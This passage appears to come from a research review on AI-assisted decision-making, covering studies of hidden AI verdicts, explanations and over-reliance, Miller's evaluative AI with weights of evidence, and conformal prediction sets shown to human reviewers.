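Hase and colleagues want explanations that help people predict what a model will do, so they use the same difference to measure how good an explanation is. A high score is therefore bad for a designer who wants to keep the verdict hidden. They also trained models with a penalty for explanations that merely restate the answer. The penalty might remove a sentence like "the answer is exhaustion", but the training still rewards explanations that let a reader deduce the answer.

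Reviewers can also guess the hidden verdict wrong. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people start by assuming the AI judges as they do, then revise that assumption when its explanation differs from the one they would have given. If so, a reviewer could easily mistake a vague explanation for agreement. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) looked at six AI set-ups for reviewing scientific papers, four of which leaned toward acceptance or rejection without stating a decision. Two raters tried to infer the decision from the tone. In 25 contested cases that a human auditor settled, one rater's reading matched the auditor's 64% of the time and the other's matched 28% of the time. Most reviews are probably clearer than these, but a reviewer who misreads the tone is influenced by a verdict the AI never reached.

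### Learning from an AI that was never wrong

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times: in a test of what the person already knew, in a question where a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant might offer help, and in a test of what the person had learned.

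The researchers tried three forms of help in separate experiments with 221 to 268 people each. In one, people saw a recommended meal and an explanation. In another, they answered first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation. The explanation stated the fact that favored the right meal, so anyone who noticed the avocado in one of the pictures could work out the answer.

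The table shows how much people improved on their first test score, as a share of the improvement that was possible. For example, a rise from 50% to 75% correct counts as 0.5. For comparison, the same people also answered questions without AI help and learned only whether they were right.

| Form of help | Improvement with help | Improvement without help | Learning after help | Learning without help |
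|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Every form of help improved people's immediate decisions, but only the explanation on its own led to significantly more learning. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with 270 new people and got the same result. They did not randomly assign people to the three forms of help, so comparisons between the rows are less reliable than comparisons within them.

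The researchers treated learning as a sign of mental engagement because people rarely pick up facts in passing unless they process them carefully. Existing engagement questionnaires were better suited to schoolwork than to a six-minute quiz. They think people who see a recommended meal can choose it without thinking about the explanation, whereas people who see only the explanation have to connect it to the two meals.

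The instructions described the Meal Assistant as usually but not always right. In fact it was always right, as Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge, so the study can't measure over-reliance. Someone who blindly followed every hint would have scored perfectly on the questions that came with help. Learning is also a limited sign of critical thought, since a person can remember that avocados are fatty without considering whether that fact is enough to answer the question.

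### What happened when the AI made mistakes

Buçinca, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) later tested the same design in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using an AI that was wrong on a little over a quarter of cases. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, and a kinesiology expert had determined the right answers. For Daniel, who wants to become more flexible and lose weight, the AI explained that pilates supports flexibility goals. Each explanation described a benefit of an exercise from the set the AI preferred, so it largely revealed the verdict.

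When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For someone who wanted flexibility, for example, the explanation might be that running "maximizes the intensity the person is capable of exerting". Checking that fact would not have exposed the mistake, so the reviewer had to notice that intensity was the wrong consideration.

In a first experiment with 316 people, over-reliance was higher with explanations alone than with any other form of help, including explanations with recommendations. The researchers had not predicted this, and software had chosen which help people saw, so the cases shown with each form of help may have differed. They therefore tested the result as a hypothesis in a second experiment with 964 people, in which one randomly assigned group saw only explanations throughout and another saw explanations with recommendations.

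The result depended on need for cognition, a personality trait defined as the inclination to take on demanding thinking voluntarily. The team measured it with four questionnaire items and split people into high and low groups. Among people low in the trait, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but also over-relied more. The data did not support the hypothesis for people high in the trait.

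The evidence for this is modest. Both differences had a p-value of 0.04, and they rest on roughly 150 people who each saw four AI mistakes. The researchers found no significant differences in learning when they compared all six conditions. But they had predicted the extra over-reliance, which makes chance a less likely explanation for it.

Buçinca and colleagues used the raw rate of over-reliance, which includes errors people would have made anyway. Random assignment should make those errors about equally common in the two groups, so the difference between their rates is still informative, but it doesn't show how much worse either group did than people with no help.

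### Policies that choose the kind of help

The main aim of the study was to train software to choose the help for each question. It had four options: no help, an explanation, an explanation with a recommendation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who received these forms of help largely at random. They then used Q-learning, a method that estimates from past records how much reward each action brings in each situation. The reward was

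r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person's current answer is right and d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 trains a policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains a policy for learning.

The accuracy policies tended to show a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and nothing when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the policies sometimes offered the button to people low in need for cognition, which was nearly the same as showing nothing because these people had pressed it only 21% of the time. In both experiments, people did better with the accuracy policies than with a recommendation and explanation on every case. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

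But Buçinca and colleagues supplied the software with information about which of the AI's answers were wrong. They did this to keep the experiment simple, and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. An organisation with that information could correct the AI without a reviewer. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate what such a policy would achieve with a real confidence score, which is sometimes high for wrong answers.

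The policies for learning were quite different. For people low in need for cognition, these policies showed explanations alone more often than any other option, apparently regardless of whether the AI was right. The researchers think this is because even the misleading explanations contained true facts. The learning policies were also less successful. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with them than with the accuracy policies, but the second experiment found no such difference.

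### Engagement without independence

A person can learn from a case while getting it wrong. For example, someone who thinks hard about the explanation may learn that running is intense exercise and then choose running for a person who wants flexibility. In the first experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found practically no correlation between learning and over-reliance (r = 0.008, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.12). They had expected people who engaged more to rely less on wrong advice. They suggest that some people over-rely because they barely read the explanation, while others read it and find it plausible.

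If a designer hides the AI's verdict to protect reviewers' independence but shows one-sided reasons, reviewers who study those reasons closely could make the same errors as the AI more often. Hiding the verdict may even add to the problem, because a reviewer who works out the answer from the AI's hints may regard it as their own. Reading time, effort and learning are worth measuring, but they can't replace measuring accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

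### Explanations from language models

These two studies used short, carefully designed explanations. Language models write longer and more fluent ones. Several recent experiments tested explanations written by language models but left the verdict visible, so they give only indirect evidence about hiding it.

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts, and the researchers arranged for 80% of them to be right. The table shows how often people were wrong when GPT-4 was wrong.

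| What people saw | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |

Adding written reasoning to the verdict significantly increased over-reliance compared with the verdict alone, but adding highlighting did not. For tutors, the verdict alone raised over-reliance by about 14 percentage points, and the verdict with reasoning raised it by about 23. If the reasoning has this much influence of its own, some of that influence would probably remain after a designer removed the verdict. The first five suggestions people saw were always right, which may have made people more trusting than usual.

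Two other papers give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on an AI's predictions without improving average accuracy. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw justifications.

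The main exception comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 47.5% of the time with a language model's explanation and 27.5% with only its prediction. People given the explanation also agreed with correct predictions more often (89.2% versus 62.5%). The reported statistics imply only about 20 people per group, but the gains are large.

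One possible reason is that a reader can check a logical argument step by step. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the exercise task, by contrast, checking the explanation did little to help people judge whether the answer was right.

*AI Watchdog* also describes a study in which showing parts of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. This may be a drawback of hiding the verdict on problems like these, because a reader who sees the conclusion can check whether the reasoning leads to it, and a gap between the two is sometimes the clearest sign of a mistake.

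## Evaluative AI: evidence for and against each hypothesis

Even with its verdict removed, an AI's explanation still supports only the AI's answer. Evaluative AI lets the reviewer examine other answers too. The reviewer names a possible answer, or hypothesis, and the tool returns evidence for and against it. The tool need not recommend any answer. In an experiment with 302 people, those who worked this way were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones than those who saw a recommendation. But they still followed the AI on about half of its mistakes, and two later experiments found no gain in overall performance.

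### Feedback on the reviewer's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, introduced evaluative AI by describing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure, and Miller argues that most AI decision tools are built this way. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather have, all but three chose Prudence.

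Explanations do little to change this. If a reviewer asks why a tool recommended A instead of B, it usually gives points for A and against B. A reviewer who suspects that B is right gets no help in making the case for it. Under Miller's proposal, the tool would also give the strengths of B and the weaknesses of A, whatever probability the model assigns to each. He regards hiding the verdict as only a partial fix. When the remaining explanation covers only the AI's preferred answer, as in the experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, the reviewer still gets no help in evaluating the alternatives.

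Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It lists seven possible diagnoses and puts the three it rates as likely in bold. If the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis. The asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. The clinician can then look at melanoma in the same way. The bold type reveals part of the model's assessment, and Miller says only that such tools do not "necessarily" give recommendations, so the framework does not strictly require the tool to hide the model's conclusion.

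### Why the reviewer goes first

Miller's argument starts from how people diagnose problems. They use abductive inference, reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. In the account he takes from the philosopher Charles Peirce, a person notices something surprising, guesses at some causes, looks for evidence that supports or undermines each guess, and settles on the one that fits best. New evidence can reopen the question. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues suggests that experts work in much the same way, using intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then checking those one at a time.

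A recommendation gives the reviewer something else to work out. A doctor who is shown "melanoma" has to figure out why the software gave that answer, as well as what is causing the patient's symptoms. Ordinary explanations mainly help the doctor understand the software, while evidence for and against each diagnosis helps the doctor work out what is wrong with the patient.

Recommendations may also cause fixation, in which reviewers look for support for one hypothesis without considering others. Miller thinks fixation underlies both over-reliance and under-reliance, because some reviewers fixate on the AI's answer while others distrust the tool and fixate on their own.

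Miller wants tools to prevent fixation by starting from the expert's first guess and then challenging it. He draws on a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it. Miller therefore objects to designs that try to suppress intuition in favour of slow, structured thought.

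This approach depends heavily on the quality of the reviewer's guess. A tool that responds only to hypotheses the reviewer names can't help someone who never thinks of the right one, which presumably happens more often with novices. Miller partly addresses this by letting the tool suggest likely options, as his sketch does with bold type.

He also limits the design to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore. For decisions at scale, he accepts that recommendations may work better. These limits exclude much ordinary review work. Reading screening mammograms, for example, has high stakes, but a radiologist may read dozens in a session.

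Miller expects two problems even where the design fits. People who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence as well, although he hopes that control over what they examine will keep them engaged. Many people will probably also like the design less, because weighing several hypotheses is more work than accepting one.

### How to weigh a piece of evidence

To build such a tool, a designer needs a way to calculate how strongly each feature of a case supports each hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is:

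weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The numerator is the probability of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

Suppose a patient has a fever and is sneezing, and the only possible causes are flu and a cold, which are equally common. The figures below are made up. The logarithms are to base 2, so each point doubles the odds.

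| Feature | Flu patients who have it | Cold patients who have it | Ratio | Weight for flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 80% | 10% | 8 | +3 |
| Sneezing | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | | | 4 | +2 |

The fever is strong evidence for flu, and the sneezing is weaker evidence against it. A total of +2 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of flu. For a cold, the weights are −3 and +1, which add up to −2. (Adding the weights assumes that, among people with the same illness, having a fever doesn't make sneezing more or less likely.)

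The tool hides the model's verdict and shows the clinician only the separate weights. But anyone who adds up the weights gets the verdict, flu, and can also work out the model's confidence.

The sum shows which hypothesis is more likely only if the hypotheses were equally likely at the start. If colds were eight times as common as flu, the starting odds for flu would be 1 to 8, or −3 on this scale. Adding +2 gives −1, or odds of 1 to 2, so a model that took the starting odds into account would diagnose a cold. The weights for fever and sneezing would not change, because they measure only how far the evidence should shift the odds. A clinician who reads a positive total as "probably flu" would therefore make a serious mistake.

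With three or more hypotheses, the sum of the weights is a good but imperfect guide to the model's verdict. Le and colleagues treat the highest total as the model's choice whenever the starting probabilities are equal, but this can fail because "not h" then combines several alternatives. Suppose one feature has probability 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 under answers A, B and C, and another has probability 0.20, 0.52 and 0.28. B is narrowly the most probable answer, at 50% against 48% for A, but the weights add up to about 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. In most cases the same answer will have both the highest probability and the highest total, and a reviewer can see which hypothesis has the longest positive bars without exact arithmetic.

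When there are two hypotheses with equal starting odds, the AI chooses the one favoured by the total weight of evidence, so the total favours the wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong. The tool shows evidence on both sides, but the balance is misleading in exactly the cases where reviewers need to catch a mistake. To catch it, the reviewer has to notice that some of the evidence deserves less weight than the tool gives it.

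Le and colleagues include a term for this. They multiply each weight by an importance factor that the human expert sets:

total = γ₁ × weight₁ + γ₂ × weight₂ + …

If a skin-cancer model gives a lot of weight to dense hair in the image, a clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant can in effect set the γ for hair to zero. In the flu example, a doctor who learns the thermometer was faulty would drop the +3 for fever, leaving −1, and diagnose a cold. Reviewers can correct the AI this way, but not if they are given only a recommendation.

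### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online and asked them to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw each house's construction quality, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and air conditioning. The researchers told participants that the first three were more important because they are hard to change. Participants divided 100 points among the three price ranges to show how likely they thought each one was.

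A simple statistical model supplied the weights, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays:

- The recommendation group saw the model's prediction and the six weights for that prediction.
- The explanation group saw the same six weights, but neither the prediction nor the price range they referred to.
- The hypothesis group could choose any of the three price ranges from a list and see its weights, with the prediction hidden.

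The explanation group had a harder inference to make than people in the exercise study, where each hint more or less gave the answer. A training example shows the intended reasoning. All six features of a house supported the hidden prediction. The house's construction was only average, so the prediction couldn't be "high". Its age of 58 years carried little weight, but old age should count strongly toward a low price, so the prediction had to be "medium" rather than "low".

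The researchers chose 12 houses so that the model was wrong on six of them, three with high confidence and three with low. Participants did not know this.

| | Recommendation | Explanation only | All hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (AI wrong) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance (AI right) | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Agreement when AI right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreement when right minus over-reliance | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |
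| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The third row is 100% minus under-reliance, and the fourth is the third minus over-reliance. Someone who always followed the AI, or who ignored it and guessed, would score zero on the fourth row. The recommendation group's score shows that it hardly distinguished good advice from bad. The explanation group did no better, because its members followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, by nearly the same amount. Only the hypothesis group was more selective. It had the explanation group's lower over-reliance and most of the recommendation group's agreement with right answers.

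(The 22 points may be a slight underestimate. Le and colleagues describe over-reliance as making the same choice as a wrong AI, but their formula counts any wrong choice on those questions. With three price ranges, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.)

A second experiment, in which 95 new people had to explain each choice in writing, suggests why the groups differed. People in the explanation group often stopped using the weights and judged from the facts about the house, probably because they couldn't tell what the weights were evidence for. People in the hypothesis group cited the evidence more than either other group on 10 of the 12 questions, which is some evidence against the worry that reviewers would ignore it.

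The results did not support Miller's other worry, about extra work, either. The hypothesis group took no longer than the recommendation group and did not rate the task as significantly more difficult. But they also didn't feel more in control, which was supposed to be one of the main benefits. Each person saw only one display, so they had nothing to compare it with.

### How much better were the decisions?

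Le and colleagues measured the quality of decisions with the Brier score, which compares stated confidence with what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Each answer's score is the squared difference between the person's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. The hypothesis group averaged 0.267, compared with 0.290 for the recommendation group and 0.295 for the explanation group. Both differences were statistically significant but not large. A person who put 50% on every answer would have scored 0.25, so all three groups were overconfident on average.

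A Brier score can improve because people make better choices or because they are less confident. A person who is right 54% of the time and always 80% confident scores about 0.32. If the same person makes the same choices at 60% confidence, the score improves to 0.25. The hypothesis group's lower over-reliance suggests that it did choose better, but some of its gain in Brier score may come from lower confidence.

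The published rates also imply an upper bound on accuracy. On the six houses the AI got right, people were right exactly when they agreed with it. On the other six, they were right no more often than they avoided over-reliance. Overall accuracy was therefore at most 54% for the recommendation group, 52% for the explanation group and 61% for the hypothesis group.

The ranking of the two designs depends on the AI being wrong half the time, which is unusual. If the AI were right on 90% of houses and the rates stayed the same, the recommendation group would be right about 77% of the time and the hypothesis group about 73%, because agreeing with the AI would nearly always be correct. The two designs break even when the AI is right on roughly 76% of cases. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate AI. Still, the hypothesis design can lower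 average accuracy while making people nearly twice as likely to catch the AI's mistakes (47% against 26%).

The experiment's biggest weakness is that it had no unassisted group, so we can't tell how much of the 53% over-reliance came from the evidence. The houses that the model misjudged were probably misleading for people too, since they saw the same six facts. For example, almost anyone would underestimate the price of a house that sold for a lot despite a poor kitchen and a dull location.

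If people in the explanation group mostly ignored the weights, their 54% may be close to what people would have managed alone. In that case, showing the evidence for every hypothesis did no visible harm where the AI was wrong and raised accuracy from 59% to 76% where it was right. This would match what Jain and colleagues found when they showed fact-checkers quotations without a verdict. But this is a guess, because the written reasons came from different people, and having to give reasons can change how someone decides, which is why the researchers ran that experiment separately.

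The participants were also not experts, and they had no information about a house beyond what the model was given. A surveyor who had walked through the building could spot things missing from the six facts. The experiment may therefore understate what a reviewer with independent information could do.

### Misleading weights

In one question, the house had sold for a high price, but every weight supported "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Le and colleagues report that all participants chose "medium".

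Nobody had told these people which answer to choose, but they drew the natural conclusion from the evidence, which was the same as the model's. On another question, the evidence for "low" and for "medium" was mixed and about equally strong. Several people noticed the tie, became less sure and went back to the facts about the house. Showing all the hypotheses can thus reveal that the model is uncertain, even without a confidence score, but it doesn't produce this warning when the model is confidently wrong.

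Weights can mislead if the model learned from too few cases, or from cases unlike the current one. They can also mislead if the model lacks a fact that would change the answer, such as a recent renovation.

A less obvious cause is double counting. The model in the house-price study treated features as independent within each price range, but real features seldom are. Suppose the tool in the flu example also records chills, with the same weight as fever. The total rises from +2 to +5, and the tool's estimated chance of flu rises from 80% to 97%. But if everyone with a fever also has chills, and nobody else does, the chills add no information and the correct estimate is still 80%. The doctor sees two strong and seemingly separate reasons to diagnose flu. House features overlap in a similar way, since a well-built house is more likely to have a good kitchen.

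A reviewer could correct for this by giving one of the two symptoms less weight, but they would have to know how the features are related and suspect that the model doesn't account for it. A display that grouped related features, or gave them one joint weight, would make the problem easier to see.

### Moving the design to skin cancer

Unlike house-price data, a photograph has no ready-made features, and a weight on a single pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) therefore built a tool that first finds larger visual patterns in a close-up image of a skin lesion and then calculates how strongly each pattern supports each of seven diagnoses.

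One version of the tool uses 12 named patterns from a clinical checklist, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil. The other finds its own patterns and labels them only with numbers. For "Feature 3", for example, it outlines the area in the image and shows five other images with the same pattern. The numbered version could pick up signs that the checklist omits. But the clinician has to work out what each pattern is before judging whether it matters, and a reviewer can't sensibly overrule a feature without being able to interpret it.

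Switching to weights of evidence had little effect on the model's accuracy. On 140 test images, the best-performing original network had an F1 score of 80.3. F1 combines how many cases of each disease a model finds with how many of its diagnoses are right. With weights of evidence, the score was 80.6 using eight numbered patterns and 79.5 using the named patterns. The evidence on the screen is therefore about as good as the original model's verdicts, but these scores don't measure whether doctors who see the evidence catch more mistakes.

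The training images raise the problem of starting odds again. The researchers balanced them so that the model saw 1,000 examples of each diagnosis, which helps a model learn the rare diseases. But harmless moles are far more common than melanomas in an ordinary clinic, and the weights don't reflect this. Doctors have to account for the difference themselves, or they will diagnose too many melanomas.

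The tool also lets the reviewer stop early. *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, a tutorial for a similar skin-lesion interface, tells users that they can select any of the seven diagnoses and needn't look at them all before saying how likely each one is. Reviewers who check only their own first idea learn less about the model's verdict, so they are harder to sway. But if that idea has decent support, they may never find out that another diagnosis has much more. Requiring reviewers to open all seven would fix this, but it would take more work and make it easy to infer the model's answer by comparing the evidence.

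### Two studies with no overall gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested one part of Miller's proposal, giving people evidence for and against each option. This did not significantly improve their decisions. Participants made only limited use of the evidence, as Miller had feared, so the average result would understate any benefit to those who did study it.

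Kornowicz's study and the house-price study measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the house-price study, Le and colleagues made the AI wrong on half the questions and counted agreement separately for its right and wrong answers. Kornowicz measured performance, efficiency and how people felt about the tool. An average over all cases can hide a change in over-reliance. For example, the house-price figures imply that if the AI were right 76% of the time, people shown recommendations and people shown hypotheses would be equally accurate, even though one group would follow the AI on 74% of its mistakes and the other on 53%.

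Miller argues that evaluative AI fits the way people naturally think and should therefore lead to better decisions. Kornowicz's experiment found no such improvement in overall performance, which counts against the effect being strong and general.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a newer experiment with 290 people, compared the two designs and found identical performance. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to reach a decision.

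The analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart. The threshold is how much evidence the person wants before giving a particular answer. If H is the share of sick patients a doctor flags as sick, and F is the share of healthy patients the doctor flags by mistake, then:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

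threshold = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose two doctors each see 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. The first misses 20 sick patients and wrongly flags 20 healthy ones. The second misses 13 and wrongly flags 29. They make 40 and 42 mistakes, so their accuracy is almost the same, and both have a sensitivity of about 1.7. But the second doctor has a lower threshold, −0.3 instead of 0, and so misses fewer sick patients but wrongly flags more healthy ones.

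A lower threshold can be reasonable. If the AI is usually right, its recommendation is evidence, so a sensible person needs less evidence from elsewhere. The danger is that people will look no further when the recommendation is wrong, which is when looking further would have helped. Whether the shift is good overall also depends on which errors do more harm. A clinic that screens for cancer may accept extra false alarms, but a court might not.

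### Doctors and language models

Expert reviewers might use evidence differently from the volunteers in the house-price study. They can judge which features matter and have hypotheses worth testing, but they may also need the tool less. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* offers indirect evidence. It summarises experiments from an August 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, in which people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Clinicians were better than other participants at resisting wrong advice, and they performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

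The experiments did not test evaluative AI, but one finding supports having reviewers give a hypothesis before they see the AI's evidence. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view. The researchers suggest that interfaces could require an initial hypothesis before showing any AI output. Reviewers already supply a hypothesis in Miller's design, but a hurried reviewer could click the first diagnosis in the list just to see the tool's output.

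In the same experiments, explanations from a language model were especially persuasive and raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong. Participants often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. A weight of evidence is a calculation, so people can check it against data and compare its size across hypotheses. A language model asked for evidence on both sides would instead write two passages of prose, and the more convincing one may not have the stronger evidence. ChatGPT's two-sided arguments in the study by Si and colleagues had this weakness.

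A combined design could limit the language model to describing evidence that a separate system had found and weighed. The reviewer would get readable text and could still inspect the weights. The design would need to be tested with expert reviewers and an unassisted group, on enough cases where the weights favor the wrong hypothesis.

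## Showing several possible answers without choosing one

A shortlist shows several possible answers from the start and leaves the choice to the reviewer, whereas an evaluative AI tool responds only after the reviewer has proposed a hypothesis. A list without ranking or scores hides which answer the AI rates highest, but the AI still determines which answers the reviewer considers. In several experiments, shortlists made people more accurate on average. But when the right answer was missing, many people picked a wrong one from the list, and in one experiment people given such a list did much worse than people who had no help.

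Shortlists suit questions with many possible answers, such as which disease a patient has. On a yes-or-no question, a list with one answer is a verdict, and a list with both only tells the reviewer that the AI is unsure. (The debate display that Jain and colleagues tested argued for both answers, but it brought no gain.)

### Building a conformal prediction set

The simplest shortlist is the AI's top three answers. Its length never changes, so an easy case gets two needless options and a hard one may get too few. Conformal prediction varies the length, and it lets the designer choose how often the list will contain the right answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard method:

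1. Collect n calibration cases with known right answers.
2. Give each case a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the AI assigned to the right answer. A high score means the AI thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Choose an error rate α, the share of cases on which the list may miss the right answer.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold q.
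5. For each new case, list every answer for which 1 − p is no higher than q.

The method then guarantees that

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, and the designer accepts an error rate of 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The list therefore includes every answer that the AI gives a probability of at least 30%.

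| New case | Mole | Melanoma | Carcinoma | Wart | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lesion | 48% | 35% | 12% | 5% | Mole, melanoma |
| Second lesion | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Mole |
| Third lesion | 26% | 28% | 24% | 22% | Empty |

The guarantee holds because, when a new case from the same source is ranked by score with the nine old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. Eight of those positions are within the threshold. The AI doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one produces longer lists.

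But the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for particular groups, such as cases with long lists. It can also fail if new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example because a clinic has bought a different camera.

The second lesion's list has only one answer, so the AI has in effect chosen for the reviewer. The reviewer can also infer that the AI is confident. Such lists can be very common. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) built sets with an error rate of 5% for 25,000 photographs. About 56% of the sets had at most one label, and 3.9% of those left out the right answer. A reviewer would have seen roughly 540 mistakes with no alternative shown. A designer could require at least two options, but then the length of the list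 would reveal less about the AI's doubt.

### Do prediction sets help people?

A prediction set doesn't show how likely each option is, so it's unclear how a reviewer should combine it with their own judgment. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a set "underdefined" for this reason, especially when an expert has information that the model doesn't.

Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some people had no help, some saw the AI's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set. Neither list showed rankings or scores, and people could choose an answer that wasn't listed.

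On all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people who saw three answers, and also more accurate than people with no help. On the emotions task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three answers. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, so the advantage came from the conformal sets' varying length and smaller average size.

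The gains were largest where the set had only one member, so much of the benefit may have come from cases where the AI in effect gave a single answer. On two of the three tasks, the AI's top answer was more accurate than people with either kind of help. On objects that the AI recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people tended to do worse with conformal sets than without them.

Participants knew how often their list should contain the right answer, and people with conformal sets chose from the list at about that rate. This doesn't show that their trust was well placed, because the times they answered outside the list may not have been the times it lacked the right answer. For photographs, the top-three lists missed the right answer about 5% of the time, and people answered outside them only about 3% of the time. Even if every such answer was right, people recovered from at most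 about 60% of the misses. Participants also learned the right answer after each response, which would have helped them judge the list, but few reviewers get such quick feedback in real work.

### When the right answer is missing

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simple models of a person choosing from a prediction set. One always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, and the other picks at random. Both are always wrong if the right answer is missing. Real people can do better if the design lets them reject the whole set.

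*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict rule, under which people had to choose one of the answers the AI showed, with a lenient rule that added an "Other" option. The 2,751 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People on their own were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI 84.8%. Across the settings that worked well, people were more accurate under the strict rule.

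Under the strict rule, people always answer wrongly when the set omits the right answer. Under the lenient rule, some people found the right answer outside the set, but this happened less often than people giving a wrong answer when the right one was in the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez think this explains why the strict rule did better. The comparison is imperfect because some of those wrong answers were presumably in the set too, so the strict rule would not have prevented them.

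The strict rule raises average accuracy by preventing the reviewer from correcting the AI. If the set has one member, the reviewer has no decision to make. That may be acceptable for labelling photographs, but it defeats the purpose of having a reviewer as a safeguard.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define this cost as counterfactual harm:

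harm = P(right alone, but wrong when choosing from the set)

If the sets miss the right answer in 10% of cases, and people would have been right alone in half of those, the strict rule harms at least 5% of all decisions, even when average accuracy rises. We can't observe the same person making the same decision both ways, so any estimate of harm needs an assumption. In the earlier paper, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If so, all the harm comes from sets that miss the right answer.

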